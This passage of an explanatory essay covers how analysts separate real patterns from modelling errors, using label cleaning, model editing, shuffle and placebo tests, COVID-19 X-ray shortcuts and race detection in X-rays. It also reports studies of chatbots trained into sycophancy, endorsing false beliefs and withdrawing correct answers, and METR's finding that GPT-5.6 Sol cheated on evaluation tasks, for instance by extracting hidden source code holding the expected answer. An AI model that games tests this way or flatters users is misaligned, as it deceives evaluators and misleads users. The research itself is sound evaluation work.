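Filters also fail when many labels are wrong in the same way. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that labelling errors in RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 document images, were frequent and systematic because nobody had specified the boundaries between categories. A model trained on these labels learned the mistaken convention and gave the wrong labels high confidence, so the auditors had to rely on human review. If reviewers label according to a shared prior belief, a filter trained on their labels would have the same problem and could flag the few correct labels that contradict that belief.

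Shah, Van Tricht and colleagues (2026) tested both situations in *Embeddings based Anomaly Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets*. They work on WorldCereal, a system that maps the world's crops from satellite data. Their filter compares each field with nearby fields that have the same crop label, and flags those whose satellite record looks very different. When they planted scattered errors, the flagged fields contained 2.5 to 5 times as many errors as a random selection of fields would. When they corrupted every label from one source, the filter did no better than chance, because the corrupted fields all resembled one another.

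Conservative cleaning improved the crop model, while heavier cleaning made it worse. Some of the gains may be overstated, since the paper reports the best of eleven treatments for each region. It also acknowledges that the filter may flag a valid but very unusual field.

Shah and colleagues show how easily a team could misread such a filter's success. They left their trained models unchanged and gave less weight to the flagged fields in the test data, and the measured accuracy rose for 54 of 55 crop models. As they point out, this alone can't show that the labels were wrong, because the fields might have been correctly labeled but hard to classify. Giving less weight to hard cases raises the measured accuracy even when their labels are correct.

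### Editing a model to match domain knowledge

The filters described so far look for unusual values or labels, but a team can also delete data that contradicts a particular belief. *Analyzing Deviations from Monotonic Trends through Database Repair* (2025) studies how to find the smallest set of rows whose removal makes the data follow an expected trend, such as pay rising with education. Most ordinary outlier filters failed to produce the trend, and some of those that succeeded removed ten times as many rows as necessary.

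It is useful to know the smallest number of rows whose removal restores the trend. If removing five rows in 10,000 is enough, the belief nearly fits the data, and those five rows are worth checking. But a model trained on the remaining rows will show a perfect trend whether or not the real trend is perfect, and its users may take this as confirmation of the belief.

Editing the model itself leaves the records intact. This is easiest with an additive model, the kind that later exposed the asthma pattern to view. It adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic:

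score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(asthma) + …

Each f is a curve or a set of values that an expert can inspect and redraw. The expert can set asthma's contribution to zero without changing the other curves. Deleting the asthma column and retraining is less precise, because the new model may learn the same pattern from asthma medicines or other related records, where it is harder to see.

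Experts have good reason to edit a model when they know how the data arose and collecting more of the same data wouldn't correct the error. More inpatient records, for example, would only have strengthened the asthma pattern. Editing can also help when data are scarce. Suppose 90 of 300 patients in their eighties died (30%), but only 24 of 100 patients over 90 did (24%). If an expert requires that predicted risk never fall with age, the model pools the two groups and gives both a risk of 28.5%. If the true risk over 90 is 32%, the constraint reduces that group's error from 8 percentage points to 3.5.

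If the true risk over 90 is 24%, the constraint has created an error of 4.5 points that more data won't remove. A million patients with the same death rates in the same proportions would still give 28.5%. Enough evidence will eventually lead an analyst to abandon a strong prior belief, but a fixed constraint stays in place however much evidence accumulates. The team should therefore keep an unconstrained version of the model and compare the two as new data arrive.

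Large neural networks have no curves to redraw, but experts can penalise an explanation they disapprove of. Suppose a network that looks for skin cancer relies on the ruler that doctors often place beside a suspicious mole. An expert marks the ruler in each training photograph, and the team trains the network to reduce:

prediction error + λ × (sensitivity to the marked area)²

Sensitivity here means how much the prediction changes when the pixels in the marked area change slightly. A larger λ increases the penalty for relying on those pixels. This penalty makes sense when the marked area contains a ruler, because patients who photograph their own moles at home won't include one.

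Experts may mark something as irrelevant when it matters. If the skin around the mole contains an early sign of disease, for example, marking it teaches the network to ignore the sign. The network's explanations will then look better to the experts who approved the penalty, even though its diagnoses may be worse. The measure of sensitivity is also imperfect, so a network may avoid the penalty and still use information from the marked area in a way that small pixel changes don't reveal.

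An edit to the model affects the next training file indirectly, if the team uses the edited model to label new data or if reviewers accept its outputs. The new labels then reflect the expert's belief but look like observations.

### Preference training and agreeable chatbots

Companies that build chatbots face a similar problem when they train on people's preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. In the standard version, the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B is:

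1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

The company then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how this training can turn a slight preference for sycophancy into a strong habit. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief instead of correcting it.

If raters prefer the answer that agrees with a mistaken user 60% of the time, the reward model scores agreement about 0.41 higher than correction, which is the natural logarithm of 60/40. In a simplified case where all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers have another, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5^β, where β is the strength of the training. A chatbot that agreed with 20% of false claims before training would agree with 27% at β = 1, 36% at β = 2 and 65% at β = 5. If raters preferred the correction,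 the same training would reduce agreement.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) gave early evidence about what raters prefer. The researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers in terms of 23 features and estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

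The same researchers tested a reward model on 266 common misconceptions. On the hardest ones, it scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception higher than a helpful correction 45% of the time. Human raters usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Using the reward model's scores to choose answers had mixed effects, and reduced some kinds of sycophancy.

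These results concern agreement with the user's views. Rejecting an answer because it contradicts the rater's own beliefs would be much closer to discarding a surprising result, but Shapira and colleagues only conjecture that raters do this. They expect the bias to be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, and weaker when someone else does. A company could test this by giving the same answers to both kinds of rater.

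Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake higher than correction. For each prompt containing a mistake, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

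Later evidence suggests that human raters are only part of the cause. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human preferences and compared how often people preferred the more agreeable answer with how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap (percentage points) |
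|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

In the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. The gap was often large where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had a fact right. For false claims about morality or personal relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the gap depends heavily on who rates the answers and what they are asked to judge. Even a sound preference for agreeing with correct users could do harm if the reward model learns only that agreement is good.

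A chatbot can also become more sycophantic without any human raters. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. For a version of the open model OLMo 3, preference training raised that rate from 12% to 32%. Much of the training data paired an answer from a large model with one from a small model, and the large model's answer was always treated as better. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. When the researchers trained on those pairs alone, the rate reached 35%, and when they swapped which answer counted as better, it fell to 0.6%.

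The training data contained no obvious examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in just 11 examples, and the model didn't wrongly back down in any of them. Filtering out as many as 60,000 examples had little effect, because the tendency was spread thinly across the whole dataset and each example was acceptable by itself.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) helps explain why studies disagree about the origin of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models, from before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Raw models were already swayed by a claim in the question, and more by a professor's claim than by an unreliable stranger's. But the raw models that could be tested in conversation mostly kept their answers when a user merely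 said, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every assistant gave up correct answers more often than its raw version did.

This behaviour appeared before preference training began, when the models were learning from example answers. Preference training then reduced it in one family of models and increased it in another, so the studies don't support a general rule that preference training makes models more agreeable. The tests were multiple-choice and mostly used small models that answered without reasoning first, so larger current systems may behave differently.

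A chatbot that gives in this easily may withdraw a surprising but correct answer and apologise when an analyst objects. The analyst's belief then appears in the transcript as the model's own conclusion. If the company trains on that conversation, the original answer may appear only as a mistake that the chatbot corrected.

### Keeping the output, the override and the outcome apart

A team can prevent much of this damage by never letting a correction replace the output it corrects. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) advises people to document their changes and provide the original dataset alongside the modified one. For overrides, that means separate fields:

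| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Model's original output | Blast, 83% |
| Reviewer's decision | Not a blast |
| Reviewer's reason | Nucleus looks normal |
| Later outcome | Specialist panel identified a blast |

If the file had only one label field, that field would contain "not a blast" and the model's correct answer would be lost. With separate fields, the team can decide later what to train on. It can use the outcome where there is one and treat the other rejected cases as unresolved, so it doesn't have to assume that every rejected case is a negative, as in the three-round example.

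The recorded reasons for rejection become more useful as outcomes accumulate. If 30% of the cells that reviewers rejected because the nucleus looked normal turn out to be blasts, the team can label similar unresolved cells as having a 30% chance of being blasts. This works only if the resolved cases are typical, so the team should send the specialists a random sample of rejections, not just the disputed ones. For outlier filters and model edits, the team should likewise keep the deleted rows or the old curve with the reason for the change.

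The team also needs an evaluation set labelled by people who have seen neither the model's output nor the reviewer's decision. It should be a random sample of all cases, including those the model didn't flag, because a sample of detections leaves out the cases the model missed. In the three-round example, such a set would show the share of cases found falling from 100% to 70%, 49% and 34%, while the reviewers' own labels showed no change.

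For a rare pattern, this takes a lot of labelling. A set with 100 positive cases can measure a detection rate of 70% to within about nine percentage points. If one case in a hundred is positive, finding 100 positives requires labelling about 10,000 cases. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping such a monitoring set, with its natural share of positives, separate from the images used to give workers feedback. A higher share of positives in the feedback images can reduce misses.

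People can mislabel images even when they can't see the model's output. The workers on DiagnosUs never saw a model's answer, and their combined yes-or-no labels still missed 28% of the blasts when positives were rare in their feedback. The researchers could measure this because three specialists in blood disease had already labelled the images.

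## Tests that separate a real pattern from a modelling error

Analysts rarely have specialists' labels to check a surprising result against, but they can work out what else they would see if a modelling error had caused it, and look for that.

### What a pass is worth

A test helps only if a real pattern and a modelling error would tend to give different results. Suppose a real pattern passes a test 90% of the time and a modelling error passes it 30% of the time. A pass is three times as likely if the pattern is real, so by Bayes' rule:

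odds after a pass = odds before × 0.90 / 0.30

If the analyst initially thought the two explanations equally likely, a pass would raise her probability that the pattern is real to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. A failure would multiply the initial odds by 0.10 / 0.70, lowering the probability to 12.5%.

These percentages are usually guesses, but it's worth guessing before running the test, because the analyst then has to name the errors the test could catch. If she thinks a result caused by a modelling error would pass 85% of the time, a pass barely changes the odds that the pattern is real, and she should run a different test.

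### Checking the data and the code

Tracing the data from its source to the model is a good first step, since faults there are often easy to find. A list of each column's most common and most extreme values would have exposed the zero heart rates in the pneumonia records and the 99s in the World Bank's data test. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), which uses several public collections of X-rays, mentions an image with a recorded age of 238. The researchers treated that age as missing, but they put five other images, with recorded ages of 118 to 124, in the oldest age group, although almost nobody has ever lived that long. Such errors hardly matter in a large collection when they affect only five images, but they would matter if they affected thousands.

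Duplicates can be harder to find. If the same patient appears in both the training and test data, a model can score well by recognising the patient. The same study kept each known patient on one side of the split within a dataset. It could not rule out that a patient appeared in two datasets, because each dataset used its own identifiers.

Leakage occurs when the way people collect, sample or process data creates a false link between a model's inputs and the outcome. For example, a model might seem to predict pneumonia very accurately because its inputs include an antibiotic that doctors prescribe after they diagnose pneumonia. An analyst can catch this by noting when each value became available and removing any that the model wouldn't have when it needs to make its prediction. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected 20 papers that documented errors in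 17 fields. All 20 had found leakage, and together they identified 329 affected papers. Since these were papers about errors, the count shows that leakage occurs in many fields but not what share of research has it.

Next, someone else can recompute the result from the raw data and a written description of the analysis, without first reading the original code, because they may copy its mistakes. If the two answers match, a typing slip or a wrong sign is unlikely to explain the result. But two people can make the same mistake independently. More than nine in ten of the World Bank's applicants overlooked the 99s in the first state, so two chosen at random would have agreed on the wrong answer more than four times in five.

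The analyst can also run the code on synthetic data, which she generates herself so that she knows the right answer. She might first generate several hundred datasets with no effect in them. If her method should raise a false alarm in 5% of them but does so in 20%, the method itself is producing effects. She can then add an effect of known size and check whether the analysis recovers it. This test detects code that creates, hides or reverses an effect, even if everyone on the team misread the code in the same way. It can't detect a fault in the real data that she didn't include in the synthetic data.

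### Shuffled labels and outcomes that should not change

A procedure can be flawed even when its code is correct. To test for this, the analyst randomly shuffles the labels among the patients, repeats the whole analysis from the first processing step, and records the AUC, perhaps 1,000 times. The shuffled labels have nothing to do with the patients, so the AUC should average about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. If it averages 0.6, the procedure is inflating the score. A common cause is picking the most promising of thousands of variables using all the data, including the cases set aside for testing.

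The shuffled scores also show how easily chance could have produced the real one. If r of n shuffles score at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is:

p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

With 1,000 shuffles and none that match the real score, p is about 0.001.

When patients have several images each, shuffling labels by patient can reveal that the same patients appear in both the training and test sets. All of a patient's images get the same shuffled label, so a model that recognises patients will still score above 0.5. Shuffling image by image hides the overlap because it gives a patient's images different labels.

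Shuffling can't detect the antibiotic leak because it breaks the link between the antibiotic and the diagnosis along with every real link. The score falls to 0.5, just as it would for a sound model. For the same reason, shuffling can't distinguish a useful medical pattern from one like the asthma rule.

A placebo test keeps the real data but uses an outcome that should show no effect. Say an analysis finds that people vaccinated against flu were half as likely to die in winter as unvaccinated people. The analyst can repeat it for deaths in summer, when there is little flu. If vaccinated people were also half as likely to die in summer, they were probably healthier to begin with, which would explain at least part of the winter result.

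If the summer analysis finds no difference, this explanation becomes less likely, provided the analysis was precise enough to detect one. An estimate of no difference, give or take 60%, doesn't rule out a large bias. The suspected bias must also affect the chosen outcome. Comparing summer deaths would show if vaccinated people are healthier all year, but not if they are more careful to avoid crowds in winter.

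### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the source

Early in the pandemic, many teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built models the same way to find out what such models had learned. The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the following year (Allen School, 2021).

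The usual training data had an obvious weakness, because the X-rays of people with COVID-19 came from one source and those of people without it came from another. In the version that DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt, 408 positive images came from a public collection that included figures cut out of scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, however trivial, would perfectly separate the positive images from the negative ones.

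The team first tested the model on data from another place. The model did very well on held-out images from its own two sources, but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. The team then trained a model on the Spanish data, where positive and negative images came from the same region and should have been more alike. That model also did well on its own data and badly on the original data.

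A drop like this doesn't prove that the model used irrelevant cues, so the team tested other explanations. One was that complicated models may be more prone to learning accidents of the data, but a simpler neural network and a logistic regression had the same problem. Trying a different kind of model can show that a pattern doesn't depend on one algorithm, but not that the pattern is medical, because every model can learn the same false link from the same data.

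The two datasets also defined COVID-19 differently. Images from scientific papers probably showed visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those positive patients may have had normal-looking lungs. The team relabelled the Spanish images, counting them as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues made maps of the pixels that most affected each prediction. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letters that hospital staff put on an X-ray to mark left and right. These maps only indicate possible cues, so the team tested those cues by changing them directly. In one case, they swapped the letter markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and an X-ray of a patient without it. The model's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about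 280 for the positive image and rose about a millionfold for the negative one.

Pasting anything into an X-ray might distort a model's output, so the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size for comparison. None lowered the positive image's odds as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's odds more.

A model that works at a second hospital may still rely on misleading cues, because the same cues can appear in both hospitals' images. In both of DeGrave and colleagues' datasets, patients' positions differed between the positive and negative images, so a model could use position as a cue and still pass. Models could also recognise a patient's sex in both datasets, which would help if more men than women had the disease. The team concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They inferred this from the half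 of the performance that the models lost and from cues that could account for part of the rest, but they didn't measure the exact share.

Training is partly random, so the same procedure can produce different models. One team therefore audited hundreds of them, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

Later researchers have looked for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a COVID-19 detector on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each detect one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a model can separate the COVID-19 images from the rest, the property is a possible shortcut. The researchers found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but neither in three datasets that medical professionals had put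 together. A dataset that passes these tests may still contain a shortcut that nobody built a model to find, and combining it with images from elsewhere could introduce one.

*AI pitfalls and what not to do* cites work from before COVID-19 in which models predicted pneumonia by learning where an X-ray came from. MIT researcher Haoran Zhang advises each hospital to train models on its own patients when it has enough data (MIT, *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*). That avoids the drop in performance when a model moves between hospitals. But if a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a model trained there can still learn to recognise the machine.

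### Race in X-rays

Radiologists widely believed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that neural networks could do it very well. The team used three large American collections of chest X-rays and patients' self-reported race, which they treated as a social category, not a biological one. They then tried to explain the result away. The table gives the AUC for identifying Black patients.

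| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| New X-rays from the training dataset | 0.94–0.99 |
| X-rays from a different dataset | 0.96–0.98 |
| Body-mass index alone, without the image | 0.52–0.55 |
| Disease labels alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Only X-rays with no disease finding | 0.95 |
| Brightest areas, such as bone, removed | 0.94–0.96 |
| Model trained on data with equal disease distribution | 0.75 |

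The second row makes it unlikely that a quirk of one hospital explains the result. The next three show that the obvious differences between groups of patients, at least as the hospitals recorded them, carry much less information than the image. The models also worked on mammograms, with an AUC of 0.81, and on CT scans, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.96 on other hospitals' scans and on unseen scans from the training dataset.

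The last row is harder to interpret. An AUC of 0.75 is far better than guessing, but a large drop. Differences in disease may have helped the model after all, or balancing the data may have left too few images to learn from. The model did as well as usual on patients with no disease finding, which counts against disease as the main explanation.

Gichoya and colleagues also damaged the images. When they shrank an X-ray to 4 by 4 pixels, the models could still detect race, though only slightly better than chance. Adding noise reduced the AUC to 0.74–0.80, and blurring reduced it to 0.64–0.72. They also filtered out the broad shapes and kept only the fine texture. The models still performed well after the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray.

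Removing any one square of a 3-by-3 grid made little difference, and in most cases a single square was nearly as good as the whole image. If nine squares contain the same information, removing any one of them changes nothing, so an analyst who tests cues only by removing them one at a time might wrongly conclude that none of them matter. The same could be true of several weak cues spread across the image, so the researchers also needed to test each part alone.

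Gichoya and colleagues could not find the feature responsible. They ruled out many single explanations, but acknowledged that a combination of features might be part of the answer, and that some bone may have remained visible after they removed the brightest pixels. Another group had reported an AUC of only 0.66 on 1,296 X-rays from a different hospital. Gichoya and colleagues suspected that the other group's training method explained the low score, but could not check because they had no access to the data.

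### What later work on race found

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, counted how many pixels in each X-ray had each shade of grey and gave a model only the counts. At one hospital group, the model distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.74. The researchers also compared random splits of the same groups of patients and found no significant differences, so the differences between races were unlikely to come from sampling.

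The paper's headline figure is higher, an AUC of 0.77 for distinguishing Black patients from everyone else, with an accuracy of 68.5%. Another model on the same data and task had almost the reverse, an AUC of 0.68 and an accuracy of 77.0%. The researchers may have swapped the two numbers for the headline model. Their code is public, so someone with access to the data could recompute the result to check.

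Burns and colleagues also held the X-ray machine, its voltage and the exposure fixed. A model that saw the whole image still had an AUC of 0.99, so differences in equipment can't be the main explanation. When they fixed both settings, the model that saw only the counts fell to 0.40 for distinguishing Black patients from everyone else. That is worse than guessing, so someone should check the split and the labels before interpreting it.

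Holding the machine constant doesn't control for how staff position the patient. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) used an image generator to show which changes to an X-ray altered a model's prediction of race. More visible bones raised the predicted chance that the patient was Black, while larger upper lungs and higher collarbones lowered it. A panel of experts thought the collarbones might reflect whether the beam had entered from the front or the back. Differences in bone density would be expected to produce the opposite pattern, and the researchers could not fully explain the results. *RadDiff* (2026) concludes that non-biological differences, such as how hospitals take the images, largely drive the predictions. That is plausible, but a list of cues that differ between groups doesn't show how much each one contributes to the model's accuracy.

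*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart at more than one institution. Their predictions of race were less accurate, did not transfer well, and seemed to depend on known differences between the groups of patients. Gichoya and colleagues' finding may therefore not apply to every kind of medical image.

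A model that can detect race doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose disease, as Sutariya and Petersen (2026) point out in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that diagnostic models "appear to make use of this capability", based on other studies in which diagnostic accuracy differed between groups. Sutariya and Petersen cite work in which the differences in accuracy tended to disappear after researchers accounted for age, sex and disease.

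In their own experiment, they trained a model to diagnose disease, froze it, and then trained only a final layer to predict race from what the model had learned. This layer's AUC was 0.64, far lower than for models trained to predict race. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* found a similar gap in mammograms, where the AUC was 0.95 for a model trained to predict race and about 0.8 for models first trained to measure breast density.

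Sutariya and Petersen then removed parts of the image that could reveal race. Cropping each X-ray to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC for race on another hospital's data from 0.623 to 0.593 and barely changed the AUC for disease. Blacking out everything outside the lungs lowered the AUC for race further, to 0.566, but also lowered the AUC for disease from 0.742 to 0.696. On the original hospital's data, cropping made no difference to how well the model could predict race. The benefit is therefore modest, and an analyst who had tested cropping at only one hospital could have concluded either that it helped or that it had no effect, depending on the hospital.

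Several teams have confirmed the surprising result that X-rays contain information about patients' recorded race. It remains weak evidence about anatomy, because nobody has separated the effects of anatomy from the effects of how hospitals take and process the images.

### When several passes count as one

If tests fail for unrelated reasons, their evidence multiplies. Two tests like the one described earlier would move even odds to 9 to 1. But suppose both tests have the same blind spot, so that 80% of the modelling errors that pass the first also pass the second. Both tests then pass for 0.30 × 0.80, or 24%, of modelling errors. If they pass for 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%, of real patterns, the odds become:

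0.81 / 0.24 ≈ 3.4 to 1

A second test adds almost nothing if its data has the same flaw as the first test's. The early COVID-19 detectors could have passed any number of tests on new images from their original sources, because each test would have contained the same difference between the sources.

Tests at different hospitals can share a flaw too. The three chest X-ray collections that Gichoya and colleagues used all come from large American hospitals, which may position patients in similar ways. Their external tests are strong evidence that the result doesn't come from a quirk of one hospital, but they are much weaker evidence against an error caused by a practice all three share. Before adding a test, the analyst should therefore name an error that the earlier tests would miss and the new one would catch. For example, testing at one hospital in another country might reveal more than testing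 at five more in the same city.

### When only a trial will do

The asthma rule would pass nearly every test described so far, because the pattern is real. But the data could not show what would happen if doctors treated those patients differently. A randomised trial is the most direct way to answer that causal question.

To test a model that recommends admission or home care, a hospital could randomly decide which doctors see its recommendations and then compare their patients' outcomes. Randomisation makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody recorded. The trial measures the effect of showing doctors the recommendations, which depends on how often they override them. If it finds no benefit, the model may be wrong or the doctors may have ignored it, so the hospital should also record which recommendations they followed.

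Trials can be very large. Suppose 11% of patients die under current care and the hospital hopes to reduce this to 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level, each group would need almost 15,000 patients if the trial randomised patients individually, and more if it randomised doctors, because patients of the same doctor tend to have related outcomes. The effect found at one hospital also might not hold at another.

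When a trial would be unethical, as the pneumonia researchers judged theirs to be, the analyst may have to limit the model to a narrower use. For example, a hospital could use the model to forecast how many beds it will need, but not to decide which patients get them.

### When to stop, and why to decide beforehand

It makes sense for an analyst to stop testing when the next test could not change her decision, or would cost more than a better decision is worth. Suppose she will act on a pattern if it is at least 75% likely to be real, and her tests are independent, with the pass rates used above. After two passes, the odds are 9 to 1 that the pattern is real. A failure on the third test would reduce the probability to 56% and change her decision, so the test is worth considering. After three passes, the odds are 27 to 1. A failure on the fourth would still leave the probability at 79%, so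 she would act either way.

A researcher should choose the tests, the pass marks and the stopping rule before she knows the result. Otherwise she can keep testing until she gets the answer she wants. If she likes the result, she can stop at the first pass, and a modelling error that passes each test 30% of the time has an 83% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. If she dislikes the result, she can stop at the first failure, and a real pattern that passes each test 90% of the time has a 65% chance of failing at least one of ten.

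Counting every test reduces the risk of discarding a real pattern because it failed once. If a real pattern passes each test 90% of the time and a modelling error passes 30% of the time, each pass multiplies the odds in favour of a real pattern by 3 and each failure divides them by 7. Nine passes and one failure would therefore multiply the odds by 3⁹ / 7, or about 2,800, if the tests were independent. An analyst who discarded the result after the one failure would miss this evidence.

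The pass mark matters as much as the number of tests. The AUC of 0.75 in the race study could count as a pass because it is well above 0.5, or as a failure because it is well below 0.97. If the analyst chooses the mark after seeing the AUC, her prior belief will probably decide whether the result passes. Blind analysis prevents this by requiring her to choose the mark first.

A plan should still allow tests nobody thought of in advance. DeGrave and colleagues could hardly have planned to swap letter markers before their maps highlighted the markers. The analyst only has to tell readers which tests she planned and which she added later, so they can give the later ones less weight.

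### Reporting results with and without exclusions

An analyst who drops suspicious cases should report the result with and without them, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on that choice. This is harder when an earlier team has already made the exclusion. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* used records for one large X-ray collection from which someone had removed 39,323 images with uncertain labels. Its researchers reported the number, but anyone who wanted the result with those images included would have to go back to the original collection.

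A report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the choice can matter. METR (2026) tried in June to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It published three estimates of the time horizon.

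| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates differ so much because they treat cheating differently. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails four and cheats on four. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 33% if the researchers drop the tasks it cheated on.

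Dropping the runs in which the model cheated can bias the result, because the model probably doesn't cheat at random. If it cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, the remaining tasks are easier than the original set and the model looks more capable than it is. In METR's case, discarding these runs also left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

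Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how often the model completes a task within the rules. It may underestimate what the model could do if it had to work honestly, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. It could also overestimate the model's ability, since any cheating METR missed counts as success.

METR had a standard rule, so it did not have to choose one after seeing which number looked reasonable. But it didn't treat 11.3 hours as the answer, and wrote that none of the three estimates was a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It judged from the long-term trend and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. METR used a prior belief to interpret a surprising result, but it stated the belief and published the numbers a sceptic would need to dispute its judgement.

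More analysis of the same runs can't show what the model would have done without cheating. METR could get better evidence by closing the loopholes, clarifying the rules and rerunning those tasks.
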